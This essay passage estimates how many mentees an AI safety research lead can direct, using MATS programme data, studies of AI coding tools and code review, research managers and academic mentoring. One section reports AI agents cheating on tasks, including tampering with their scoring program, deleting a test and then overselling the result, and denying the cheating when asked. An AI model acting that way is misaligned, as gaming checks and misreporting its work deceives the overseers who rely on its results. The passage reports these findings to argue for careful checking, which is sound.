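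Governance mentors were at a different disadvantage. After winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues listed support for governance mentors among the changes MATS planned for later cohorts, so few of the six can have had much of a MATS record that might have earned them more scholars. The group was also so small that two more scholars would have raised its ratio of scholars to mentors from 1.3 to 1.7.

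The MATS figures are therefore consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it. They aren't enough for a governance lead to conclude that one mentee is the limit, or for an interpretability lead to assume they can direct three.

### Who chooses the project

How a project starts probably affects the number of questions more than the research area does. In the 2026 MATS programmes, some mentors assigned a project and others let the fellow propose almost anything. MATS published the mentors' descriptions of their streams for both the summer and autumn programmes.

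| Stream | Who chooses the project | Scheduled time each week |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors assign the direction | 1 hour |
| AI control | Mentor proposes several, fellow picks one or pitches another | 1 hour |
| Physical defences against pathogens | Mentors offer a short list | 30–60 minutes |
| ARC | Mentor and fellow decide together, within ARC's goals | 1–3 hours |
| Agent foundations | Mentor and fellow settle on a topic by week two | 1 hour, plus a 2-hour group meeting |
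| AI and biosecurity | Fellow proposes, mentor has to agree | Two half-hours |

Mentors who leave the choice of project open don't schedule noticeably more time than mentors who assign one. This is only weak evidence that open projects don't need more of a lead's time, because most mentors simply adopted the programme's minimum of an hour a week. The two streams with the longest meetings, ARC and agent foundations, both do mathematical work. Mentors also look for different kinds of fellows. In the AI and biosecurity stream, the fellow has wide latitude but has to drive the technical work independently, and the mentor warned applicants not to expect help debugging code. The cybersecurity mentors set the direction but give the fellow a good deal of freedom over tactics.

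Scheduled hours also don't show when mentees ask questions. Suppose a mentee with an open project has a question every 10 hours of work for the first three weeks, while choosing what to do, and every 40 hours after that. At 45 minutes a question, the mentee needs three hours of the lead's time a week at first and 45 minutes later. A lead with six hours a week could direct only two such mentees in the first three weeks, but eight from week four. Four mentees would need twelve hours a week at first, and with less time each would take longer to settle on a project.

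A lead who assigns the project does much of this thinking beforehand. If preparing a project takes six hours, and the mentee then has a question every 40 hours from the start, the lead spends 15 hours on that mentee over twelve weeks. The open project takes almost the same time, 15.75 hours, but the lead can prepare an assigned project in a quiet month when no mentee is waiting for an answer.

Other arrangements save time in a similar way. In the MATS megastream, whoever pitches a project has already thought about whether it could work. Nanda deals with most of the uncertainty before the main programme. In winter 2023–24, the pairs he accepted after his research sprint continued their sprint projects, so they arrived with a direction and some first results. His eight mentees would probably take much more of his time if they all arrived without projects.

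Assigning projects is less suitable for mentees who want to become leads. Choosing a problem is a large part of research taste, and someone who has only worked on assigned problems has had little practice at it. A lead who wants to train future leads may have to accept the time-consuming first three weeks and take on fewer mentees.

### Independent mentees on open projects

Some leads would draw the opposite conclusion about open projects. A mentee who can explore alone may not need the lead for two weeks at a time, so a lead could direct more people on open projects than on assigned ones. For example, if each mentee on an open project has one question every 80 working hours, and each question takes the lead 90 minutes, that averages 45 minutes a week per mentee. A lead with six hours a week could direct eight such mentees. A mentee on an assigned project who has a 45-minute question every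 20 hours would need twice as much of the lead's time.

The lead's answers may also help less when a field is very unsettled. Suppose a mentee faces 20 decisions and would get half right alone. In an established area, the lead might get 80% right, so asking about all 20 would produce six more good decisions. In an area where nobody knows which approach will work, the lead might get 55% right, and the same hours of discussion would produce only one more. It could then be better to have eight people try eight approaches with little direction than to guide three people closely. I think this is the best reason to have many mentees per lead in exploratory research, but it depends on the lead being honest about how little they know.

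Older management writing suggests the opposite. Graicunas quotes a rule from the British general Sir Ian Hamilton that a group can be larger when each member has less responsibility. Hamilton wanted groups of about three near the top of an organisation, where people have the most freedom, and about six near the bottom. But the rule applies less here, because eight fellows exploring separate problems mostly don't have to coordinate with each other as the heads of an army's branches do.

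A more serious problem is that the model assumes people know when they need help. On MATS's scale for research taste, scholars who could tell when they were stuck were at the midpoint, which implies that those rated lower often couldn't. Such a mentee may ask very little while heading in the wrong direction, and look to the lead just like an independent researcher. If the lead finds out only at the next question, 80 hours later, the mentee has lost a sixth of a twelve-week programme.

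One scholar in the winter 2023–24 cohort told Rocket and colleagues that a mentor had left the research direction quite open-ended, and that "I was mostly on my own". Another liked the intellectual freedom but thought more involvement from the mentor could have been useful, and got much of the necessary guidance from another scholar and a research manager. Both rated their mentorship as adding little or only a small part of the programme's value. Neither problem would have shown up in the mentor's calendar, because a lead spends no time on questions that a mentee takes elsewhere or never asks.

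There is also little evidence of leads directing many people on fully open projects. The mentor in the AI and biosecurity stream planned to have one fellow. Nanda has eight, but he chooses them after watching them work for weeks, and they work within an approach to interpretability that he has already set out. His example supports taking more mentees if they have shown they can find a good next step on an unclear problem. A lead who knows applicants only from a form would be safer assuming a question every 20 hours, at least until the first few weeks suggest otherwise.

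## How fast-changing AI tools change the number

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, can shorten an experiment considerably, so mentees bring results and decisions to the lead more often. A mentee who has a question every 20 working hours would have one sooner, which lowers the number of mentees a lead can direct. But AI also raises that number by answering questions that mentees used to bring to the lead, such as why a training run failed.

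Suppose the work runs *k* times faster and AI settles a share *a* of the questions that would have reached the lead. The lead's load from each mentee then changes by a factor of

*k*(1 − *a*)

This fits Garicano's model. AI helps workers solve more of their own problems, but it also gives them more problems a day. If work runs twice as fast and AI settles a quarter of the questions, each mentee takes 1.5 times as much of the lead's time, and a lead who could direct four can direct about 2.7. At that speed, AI would have to settle half the questions to keep the lead's number unchanged. At three times the speed, it would have to settle two thirds. All these values are illustrative.

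Fewer mentees needn't mean less research, since each one does *k* times as much. If AI settles a fraction *a* of the mentees' questions, a lead who used to direct *N* mentees now gets as much research as *N*/(1 − *a*) of them used to produce, whatever *k* is. Suppose *N* is 4 and *k* is 2. If AI settles no questions, the lead can direct two mentees, who do the work of four at the old speed. If it settles a quarter, the lead can direct 2.7, who do the work of 5.3. When the lead's time is the limit, all the extra research comes from AI settling questions the lead would otherwise have to answer.

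### How much faster the work goes

Mentees can now produce code many times faster, but *k* is probably much smaller than that speedup. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software.

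| Output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A mentee brings the lead results and drafts, so the lower rows are a better guide to *k* than the first. A finished paper is something like a release, while an intermediate result that needs a decision is more like a pull request. For a lead who could direct four mentees before, a *k* between 1.3 and 2.5 gives these limits:

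| | AI settles no questions | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| *k* = 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| *k* = 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If mentees' results and a lead's judgement combined in the same way, and counted equally to begin with, doubling the results would raise the final output by 21%, and unlimited results would raise it by 26%.

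Research also has slow stages that no coding agent can shorten. If a mentee spends 60% of the week writing code and agents make that part five times faster, the same work takes 0.6/5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of a week, so *k* is 1.9. Even instant coding would raise *k* only to 2.5. The mentee spends some of the remaining time waiting for models to train, and launching more experiments uses up the computing budget sooner. MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month each for computing.

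Neel Nanda thinks his interpretability fellows already go "way faster" with AI assistance, according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog. The commenter added that AI is particularly helpful for that kind of project, so the speed-up may be smaller on other kinds of project.

### What happened to the reviewers

Software companies have already had to decide who checks the extra work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the shared code within a year. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the share that undid earlier changes hadn't risen.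 The paper's main estimate is that AI use accounts for growth of about 1.5 times.

The company's total number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

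The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, about four times as many as before got no written comment from a reviewer.

Review also took longer. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so reviewers may not have worked 20% longer on them. Among pull requests that got a careful review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than about 114 at the peak, and more than about 73 in 2026. Times for all pull requests recovered mostly because fewer of them got a careful review.

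A lead with too many fast mentees could easily do the same, agreeing to each proposed next step after a glance at the graph. The lead's scheduled hours wouldn't change. The flat rate of reverted changes isn't very reassuring either, because broken software often fails visibly, while a wrong research conclusion can stand until someone tries to build on it.

This was one enthusiastic company, but reviewers elsewhere are paying less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Since early 2024, their human reviewers have written fewer comments per thousand changed lines, even on code with no trace of AI. In open-source projects, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned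 little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. In a fellowship, the newcomers are the mentees, whose work needs the most scrutiny.

### Which questions AI settles

None of these studies measured *a*. The nearest evidence, on AI that reviews code, is rather discouraging. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers handled 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). People submitted more work than in comparable projects at first and then less, while bots kept submitting more.

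*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers about their use of AI in code review. Nearly all had used it, and 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not show that this eliminates problems with review volume, though people with the most to review may be more likely to use AI. AI also creates a new task for reviewers, since 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

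Having a mentee ask an AI model before asking the lead is different from adding an AI tool to a reviewer's queue. The model might catch a missing baseline in a research draft, so that the lead reads the draft once instead of twice. Or it might raise twelve objections, and the mentee would then ask the lead which three matter.

The *a* in the formula should be the share of the lead's time that AI saves, rather than the share of questions it answers, because AI is likely to answer the short questions first. Suppose half of a mentee's questions take the lead 15 minutes each and half take 75. If AI answers all the short ones, it handles 50% of the questions but saves only a sixth of the lead's time. If mentees also work twice as fast, a lead who could direct four of them before could now direct 2.4. Using the share of questions for *a* would wrongly give four.

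Mentees may also believe that AI has settled a question when it hasn't. Hiring managers and research leads interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than juniors do. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while juniors often accept it uncritically and build on it, so someone later has to rewrite the result.

These are impressions from people who are mostly senior. He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineering levels in how much AI use raised output, with estimated increases of 27% for individual contributors, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them. But they counted pull requests, which is a poor measure of design quality. Juniors may well speed up about as much as seniors and still leave more problems for a senior person to find.

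Wrong answers can remove much of the saving. Suppose work runs twice as fast and AI appears to settle half the questions, so that the two effects should cancel. If one in five of its answers is wrong, and each of those later costs the lead twice as much time as the original question would have, the load becomes

2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2) = 1.4

and four mentees become 2.9.

### The cost of checking

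Somebody has to find out which answers and results are wrong. Tan (2025) argued in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck had moved that year from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. His framework checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether someone can rerun the experiments, and whether the findings hold more widely.

Agents also cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds figures for other models and notes that the margins of error are wide. For Claude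 Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The last column below assumes that a mentee relies on 20 agent runs a week and that each run carries the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost certain |
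| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost certain |

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a lead can choose one for every mentee at once. But a mentee's everyday research probably offers fewer chances to cheat than a test designed to catch cheating, so these percentages may be too high for that work.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Severe overselling like this turned up in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of those at Transluce, the organisation that published the work. If four mentees each ran 20 sessions a week, a twelve-week programme would have about 17 severe cases at the higher rate and about one at the lower. The gap could come from the users, the tasks or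 the models, so a lead can't assume either rate.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Checking for cheating takes a lot of time even when cheating is rare, because someone has to look through all the runs to find the one where it happened. At fifteen minutes a run, checking all 80 would take 20 hours a week, which is more than most leads have for all their mentoring. The mentees therefore have to do most of the checking, while the lead looks closely at the few results that a paper's conclusion depends on. If even that adds 15 minutes to the average 45-minute conversation, the load rises by another third, and a lead who could still direct four mentees because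 the two effects cancelled out can now direct only three.

Mentees may first need to learn how to check agents' work. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) described coaching junior programmers who found that agents demanded far more skill at reading code than their earlier work had. When they asked how to improve, ezyang had to think about the answer, since moving from writing code to reviewing it was hard even before AI. A mentee who has always relied on agents may find it even harder. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises using agents for all the coding in a 30-hour sprint. That makes sense for a sprint, but the resulting project gives a lead less evidence of whether an applicant could spot a bad result.

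### When mentees know the tools better

A lead's practical advice about tools can be out of date by the next cohort. The company He and colleagues studied has records of the coding tool Cursor from February 2025 and dropped it a year later, after Claude Code, which arrived around July 2025, had quickly taken over. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer by April 2026. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years.

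Mentees who use agents all week may soon be better at using them than a lead who codes for a few hours a week. A study by He and colleagues found that output kept growing with practice, reaching 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of using AI, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. Heavy users came to produce much more than the rest, though productive people may also simply use the tools more. A mentee new to agents would finish a twelve-week fellowship with far less than nine months of practice, but one who arrives with a year's practice could teach the lead and the other mentees. A mentee can show everyone a better setup in fifteen minutes of a group meeting.

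A lead's skill at judging results goes out of date more slowly. A mundane explanation for a result is just as much of a concern whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and Ethan Perez's habit of having mentees rank their next steps works with any tool. But part of a lead's taste is a sense of what is feasible, and that does go out of date. A lead who last ran experiments two years ago may turn down a project as too big for twelve weeks when a mentee with good agents could get a first result in two weeks.

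A research lead can remedy this by running a few experiments with current tools. Managers at the company in He and colleagues' study gained the most of any group, about 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. The group had only 42 managers, but a research lead who now does little hands-on work may benefit in the same way.

### More mentees or fewer

Those managers' experience is also an argument against taking on mentees. A lead who wants to advance their own research can now give some experiments to agents, which don't need references or help finding a topic. The 126 hours that seven mentees would take are worth more to a lead who can use that time to direct agents. But running more agents doesn't help a lead who aims to train researchers, because it doesn't produce the supervisors the field is short of.

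Exceeding the calculated limit may still be worthwhile if the aim is output. The lead in the earlier example has four mentees and six hours a week for questions. If work runs twice as fast and AI answers a quarter of the questions, each mentee spends about 45% of the week waiting for answers, up from 31%. But mentees get twice as much done per working hour, so each week the group does the equivalent of 177 hours of research at the old speed, up from 110. The fourth mentee adds about 29 of those 177 hours.

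This assumes that mentees stop when they are stuck, which is less true of mentees with an AI agent. While waiting to hear whether an idea is worth pursuing, a mentee can run five more experiments on it within days. That helps if the idea is good, but if it isn't, the lead has five more results to read before saying so, and the mentee is more reluctant to drop it.

A lead is more likely to be able to direct more mentees if those mentees already check their own results and mostly needed the lead for technical help. AI can take over much of that help, leaving the lead with a few decisions a week. A beginner who accepts whatever the agent produces will work faster right away but may not need any less of the lead's time, so a lead with several such beginners should probably take fewer mentees than before.

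How far to raise or lower the number is still a guess. The MATS survey of mentoring hours dates from winter 2023–24, before agents were common, and none of the developer studies recorded a research lead's time. The data from He and colleagues also stop in April 2026, several months before the models that Gray Swan tested in November. Newer models may settle more questions. If work went twice as fast and *a* reached 75%, a lead with four mentees could take eight.

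Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected AI to handle more of the day-to-day execution within two years, making people who can open new lines of research more valuable. If they are right, mentees will bring leads fewer questions about experiments and more about whether a whole direction makes sense. Questions about direction take 90-minute conversations, and it isn't yet clear how many of them AI can answer.

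## Pairs, co-mentors and research managers

A lead who has run out of hours can still take more mentees if someone else does part of the work. Two mentees can share a project, another researcher can help direct it, programme staff can keep track of progress, or a former mentee can supervise new ones. These arrangements mostly reduce the time leads spend on meetings and technical help. Leads still have to judge whether a project is worth doing, and the arrangements usually take up someone else's time.

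### Two mentees on one project

Pairing mentees on a shared project cuts the lead's time per mentee from an hour and a half a week to one hour. The lead with twelve hours a week can then direct eleven mentees instead of seven, or ten if all of them are in pairs. A pair also writes one paper instead of two. If that halves the 15 minutes a week that the lead spends on each mentee's drafts, the lead can direct six pairs.

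The lab researcher with four hours a week can direct more mentees by pairing them only if the group meeting is also dropped. Two pairs, or four mentees, would then take all four hours. Two mentees on separate projects would take three hours, leaving too little time for a third.

Partners can also unblock each other. If two mentees on separate projects each have two questions a week, the lead gets four. A pair shares one direction, and one partner can often fix a bug that has stopped the other, so the pair might bring two or three. A Providence College student who worked in a pair wrote in *From the Classroom to the Lab* that making decisions and solving problems together had made both partners more motivated.

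Partners help less with research taste. Two newcomers may agree on an uninformative experiment, and each may take the other's agreement as a good sign. This needn't ruin a project if the lead chooses people well. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, wrote that five of his eight scholars in one cohort had little experience of interpretability and were doing fantastically. If the eight worked in pairs, at least one pair had two newcomers.

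Pairing mentees makes it harder to give each one the right credit. Nanda's scholars often publish as joint first authors, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), which is fair if both did about half the work. But employers hire individuals, and a lead who only sees two mentees together may not know which of them had the good idea. The lead could ask each partner to design and present some experiments alone, and could also meet each of them alone for half an hour every four weeks. Those meetings would add 7.5 minutes a week per mentee, much less than pairing saves.

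Pairs can also work badly when one partner is much faster. The faster one may do most of the research while the other learns little, or may spend the programme teaching. Nanda reduces this risk by watching pairs work together for two weeks before accepting them. A lead who pairs people from their application forms may not notice a bad match until week three, when a quarter of a twelve-week programme has gone. If the pair then splits up, the lead has two projects to direct instead of one, and at least one of them starts late.

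### Sharing a project between leads

In the MATS megastream, each project has one primary mentor and sometimes co-mentors. Everyone on the project meets weekly, and according to MATS, some teams also meet without their mentors, for instance in a daily standup where each person briefly says what they are doing and where they are stuck. A fifteen-minute standup every weekday would take two fellows a combined two and a half hours a week and require none of the lead's time.

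Co-mentoring can easily take more of the leads' time than it saves. Suppose a pair's project takes one lead two hours a week, one in the meeting and one on messages and drafts. If two leads split the messages and drafts and took turns at the meeting, each would probably need 15 minutes a week to catch up on what the other had decided, bringing their combined time to two and a half hours. If they both came to every meeting instead, the total would be three hours.

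| Arrangement | Hours per project for each lead | Hours for both leads | Projects that two leads can direct with ten hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each project has one lead | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Two leads take turns at meetings | 1.25 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Two leads attend every meeting | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

If two people could each lead projects alone, a programme that wants more projects should let them lead separately. Co-mentoring makes more sense when the second person has too little time to lead or knows something the first doesn't. One scholar in the winter 2023–24 cohort praised a mentor's advice on research directions and learned a surprising amount of engineering from the mentor's collaborator. A co-mentor can also run the meeting when the primary mentor is away, which matters a lot when a programme has only about ten useful meetings.

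The main risk of co-mentoring is that each mentor leaves the direction to the other. The scholar in that cohort who felt "mostly on my own" had two mentors. One wanted only to code, not to discuss the larger questions, and the scholar realised this too late. The other left the direction open. Naming a primary mentor, as the megastream does, should reduce this risk.

A group of mentors at New York University planned an arrangement for the same cohort that would take less mentor time. Rocket and colleagues quote the group's notice to applicants, which offered each project a weekly hour with its own mentor, occasional individual meetings and some meetings of the whole stream. Each mentor would lead separate projects and comment on the others when useful, so mentees would get a second opinion without a second mentor at every meeting.

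### How research managers began

MATS used to offer scholars optional sessions with support staff on planning, productivity and careers. The staff did not usually meet the mentors. Two scholars with the same mentor could also see different staff, so it was hard for anyone to notice when both had the same problem.

During the autumn 2023 extension phase, MATS's London coordinator and Ethan Perez tried something closer to project management. MATS staff held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars and asked

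- how the project was going
- what was holding it up most
- how much computing the scholar was using and needed
- whether the scholar had any feedback for Perez.

The research manager then condensed the answers into a weekly report, so Perez could see the progress and problems of all his scholars in one place. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner. MATS made research management its main form of support in the next cohort.

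Scholars sometimes hide problems from a mentor, because the mentor's opinion affects whether they get an extension and perhaps a grant. They have less reason to hide them from a manager. One mentor in the winter cohort said the manager's weekly meetings had brought up small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would have caught much later or not at all. The manager had also helped the scholar structure the reports MATS required, so the mentor could concentrate on their content. This support should help with mentees who ask few questions because they don't realise they are stuck.

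But a manager who finds a problem may give the lead more work. Another mentor switched from group to individual meetings after the manager passed on scholars' feedback. With four scholars and hour-long meetings, that change would take three more hours a week. It may well have been the right decision, but it would lower the number of mentees the lead could direct.

Research managers now take on more of the work than they did in the first check-ins. One manager's account, *What I like about MATS and research management*, describes mentors meeting participants for 30 minutes a week by default and discussing only research, while the manager helps with everything else. MATS, however, tells fellows to expect at least an hour with their mentor. If a manager let the twelve-hour lead halve each meeting, the limit would rise from seven mentees to eleven, as it does with pairs. Mentors have reported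 gaining much less time than that.

### What a manager adds

After the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked scholars and mentors how much research management had helped over the ten weeks.

| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | 14% | 12% |
| Productive hours gained, median | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 21 | 8.9 |

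The median mentor's four hours come to 0.4 hours a week, a fifth of the two hours a typical mentee reported receiving. The mean is 0.9 hours a week. Neither is enough to take on another mentee who needs an hour and a half a week.

A lead with more mentees might save more time. Mentors in that cohort had about 2.7 scholars each, so the median saving is nine minutes a week per scholar and the mean is about twenty. If the twelve-hour lead saved that much on every mentee, the limit would rise from seven mentees to eight or nine. The lab researcher with four hours could still direct only two.

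Research managers probably save the lead little time because they mostly do things that the lead wouldn't have done. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the same help, but 57% said they would probably not have spent the time. A manager's help with planning may improve a scholar's research without freeing any of the lead's time.

The scholars' answers are also hard to reconcile. Ten extra productive hours over ten forty-hour weeks is a gain of 2.5%, but the median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more. Rocket and colleagues considered the two questions functionally similar. A manager could also have made the other 390 hours more useful, but it seems more likely that scholars can't estimate the gain well. They don't know how much they would have done without a manager, and MATS had no comparison group.

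In a post recruiting research managers for MATS, Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, gave a higher figure. Scholars estimated that research management helped them get 18% more done on average. With about six scholars per manager, he reasoned, a manager adds about as much as one more scholar (6 × 18% = 108%). He thought it plausible but not obvious that these numbers could be taken at face value. The 18% is an average, so it should be compared with the earlier 14%, not the 10%. A few enthusiastic people can raise an average a good deal, and a former mentee who commented on the post put the improvement at more than 100%.

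A manager also costs about as much as a fellow. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley, with a midpoint of about $12,900 a month. A fellow would cost $12,800 a month before housing and office space, counting the winter 2023–24 stipend of $4,800 and the $8,000 that MATS now provides for computing. By Filan's figures, a programme gets about the same amount of research from either, but the manager doesn't need a lead's direction. If each scholar gains only 10%, the manager adds 0.6 of a fellow, and a programme whose leads still have free hours would get more research from another fellow.

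Managers usually can't replace a lead's judgement. The MATS role requires two to five years' experience, but the experience can be in project or people management instead of research. In the winter survey, 40% of mentors who had a manager thought more research experience would make the manager better at the job. One experienced scholar working alone got useful ideas for the research plan but otherwise saw little point in the meetings.

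Managers seem most useful when the lead is less available. In its review of the extension phase that followed, MATS found that managers helped scholars more than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less engaged and scholars had to be more independent. Some junior scholars still didn't know what to ask a manager for, and MATS concluded that managers should give them more explicit guidance. This evidence is fairly rough, because only 16 of the 36 scholars answered the survey at the end and 18 took part in the follow-up.

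### Learning from postdocs and older students

University groups have long relied on experienced members to help train newer ones. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 336 biology students starting doctorates at 53 American universities and analysed data from 297 of them. Each year for four years, the students submitted something they had written alone, and two raters scored it on twelve skills, such as designing experiments and considering other explanations for a result. The students also reported who took part in different kinds of work in their laboratory.

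Students whose postdocs joined in laboratory discussions had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily over the four years. Between the third and fourth years, the odds of moving to a higher skill group, or staying in the top one, were 5.1 times as high with active postdocs and 4.5 times as high with active senior students. Neither the mere presence of postdocs in the laboratory nor anything the supervisor did made a significant difference.

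Odds make such effects look larger than they are. If 20% of students without active postdocs improved steadily, odds 4.2 times as high would mean that 51% of students with them did, about two and a half times the share. The estimates are also very uncertain. The estimate of 5.1 has a range of 1.7 to 15.6, and only 7% of students, or about twenty people, made that kind of progress between the third and fourth years. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 possible predictors, though they corrected for this, and 57% of the skill scores were missing by the fourth year.

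Supervisors may still matter. If nearly all of them take part in discussions, comparing students can't show what happens when they don't. Supervisors also choose the postdocs and largely decide what the laboratory works on. The result is better evidence that experienced colleagues can teach research skills, but only by taking part in the discussions.

Students also rely on these colleagues for technical knowledge. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, 26 of 32 doctoral students said they had mainly learned the techniques for their experiments from postdocs or more senior students. An alignment lead without such colleagues nearby has to teach the techniques, leave them to an AI model, or choose mentees who already know them.

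### One professor and 21 students

The most ambitious attempt to save a lead's time through peers comes from Northwestern University. Zhang, Easterday and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Research Studios*, describe how one professor, Haoqi Zhang, directed 21 students on 13 projects in less than twelve hours a week. Eighteen were undergraduates taking part for course credit. On typical weeks Zhang spent

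- five hours in meetings of five special interest groups, each with up to three projects and six students
- three hours in a meeting of the whole studio
- four hours helping students who asked for it.

That is about 34 minutes per student, or 55 minutes per project. The weeks before paper and grant deadlines took considerably longer.

Students planned their work in two-week periods, listing each task and its estimated effort in a shared spreadsheet. The interest group reviewed the plan at the start and the progress halfway through. A summary of all the spreadsheets showed Zhang which teams were behind. At the studio meeting, a matching system paired students according to what they needed and whom they could help. Mentors often reminded students to ask for help if they had been stuck for 30 minutes.

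Over four terms, students reported 372 cases of help, and in 89% of them the helper was working on a different project. They most often tested each other's prototypes (103 cases) or helped with web and mobile development (81). Only 41 cases concerned research direction, and in 34 of those the helper was in the same interest group and so presumably knew the topic. So students can take a lot of technical work off a lead, but they seem to help much less with decisions that need research taste.

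In two years, 36 students produced six papers and three extended abstracts, or one publication for every four students. That is a good result for undergraduates. By comparison, *Undergraduate Research Teams That Build Bridges* describes teams at a small liberal arts college that had 9 to 15 students a year and published with them about every other year. But Zhang both ran the studio and led the study, chose students by interview, and had no comparison group without the system. The students also assessed their own learning. Later work from the studio, Northwestern's DTR program, found that individual mentoring was still scarce and support still hard to organise.

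A short fellowship would have trouble copying this. Students who graduated had spent an average of three ten-week terms in the studio, so new arrivals could learn from people who already knew how it worked. Twelve-week fellows who all start on the same day have no experienced peers to learn from. A lead whose cohorts overlap could ask each experienced mentee to spend an hour or two a week helping the new ones.

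### Keeping some time with the lead

Research on undergraduates gives some idea of what happens if the lead withdraws completely. Many undergraduates work under a doctoral student or postdoc, who works under a professor. *A Social Capital Perspective on the Mentoring of Undergraduate Life Science Researchers* (Aikens, Sadselia et al., 2016) found that students mentored only by a postdoc or doctoral student still reported benefits from their research. Students who also dealt directly with the professor reported more, and those in groups where all three dealt with each other reported the largest gains in thinking and working like a scientist.

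Joshi, Aikens and Dolan (2019), in *Direct Ties to a Faculty Mentor Related to Positive Outcomes*, found much the same among more than 1,000 undergraduates. Those with no direct contact with a professor were less confident in their scientific abilities, felt less like scientists and had produced fewer talks and papers, but their career plans were no different. These were surveys, and professors may spend more time with students who already seem promising, so the contact may explain only part of the difference.

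Some groups of students are more likely than others to miss out on this contact. *Race and Gender Differences in Undergraduate Research Mentoring Structures and Research Outcomes* covers 680 students who worked with both a postdoc or doctoral student and a professor. About 72% of the men dealt directly with the professor, compared with 61% of the women. The shares were 77% for students from underrepresented minorities, 65% for white students and 58% for Asian students. A lead who waits for mentees to ask for a meeting could easily produce a similar imbalance, so it is safer to schedule one with every mentee.

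*The undergraduate-postgraduate-faculty triad*, a study of a single research group, reports that undergraduates found the postdocs and doctoral students who mentored them more approachable than the professor, but that some of these mentors expected too much and their mentoring skill varied. A former fellow supervising for the first time would probably have similar difficulties.

Even so, a former fellow can save a lead a lot of time. Suppose a former fellow supervises three new mentees on separate projects. The lead meets the former fellow for an hour and a half a week and each new mentee for an hour every four weeks. With a weekly one-hour group meeting, this takes 1 + 1.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.25 hours a week, so the lab researcher with four hours can take on four people instead of two. The former fellow gives up about four and a half hours of research a week and gets practice at leading.

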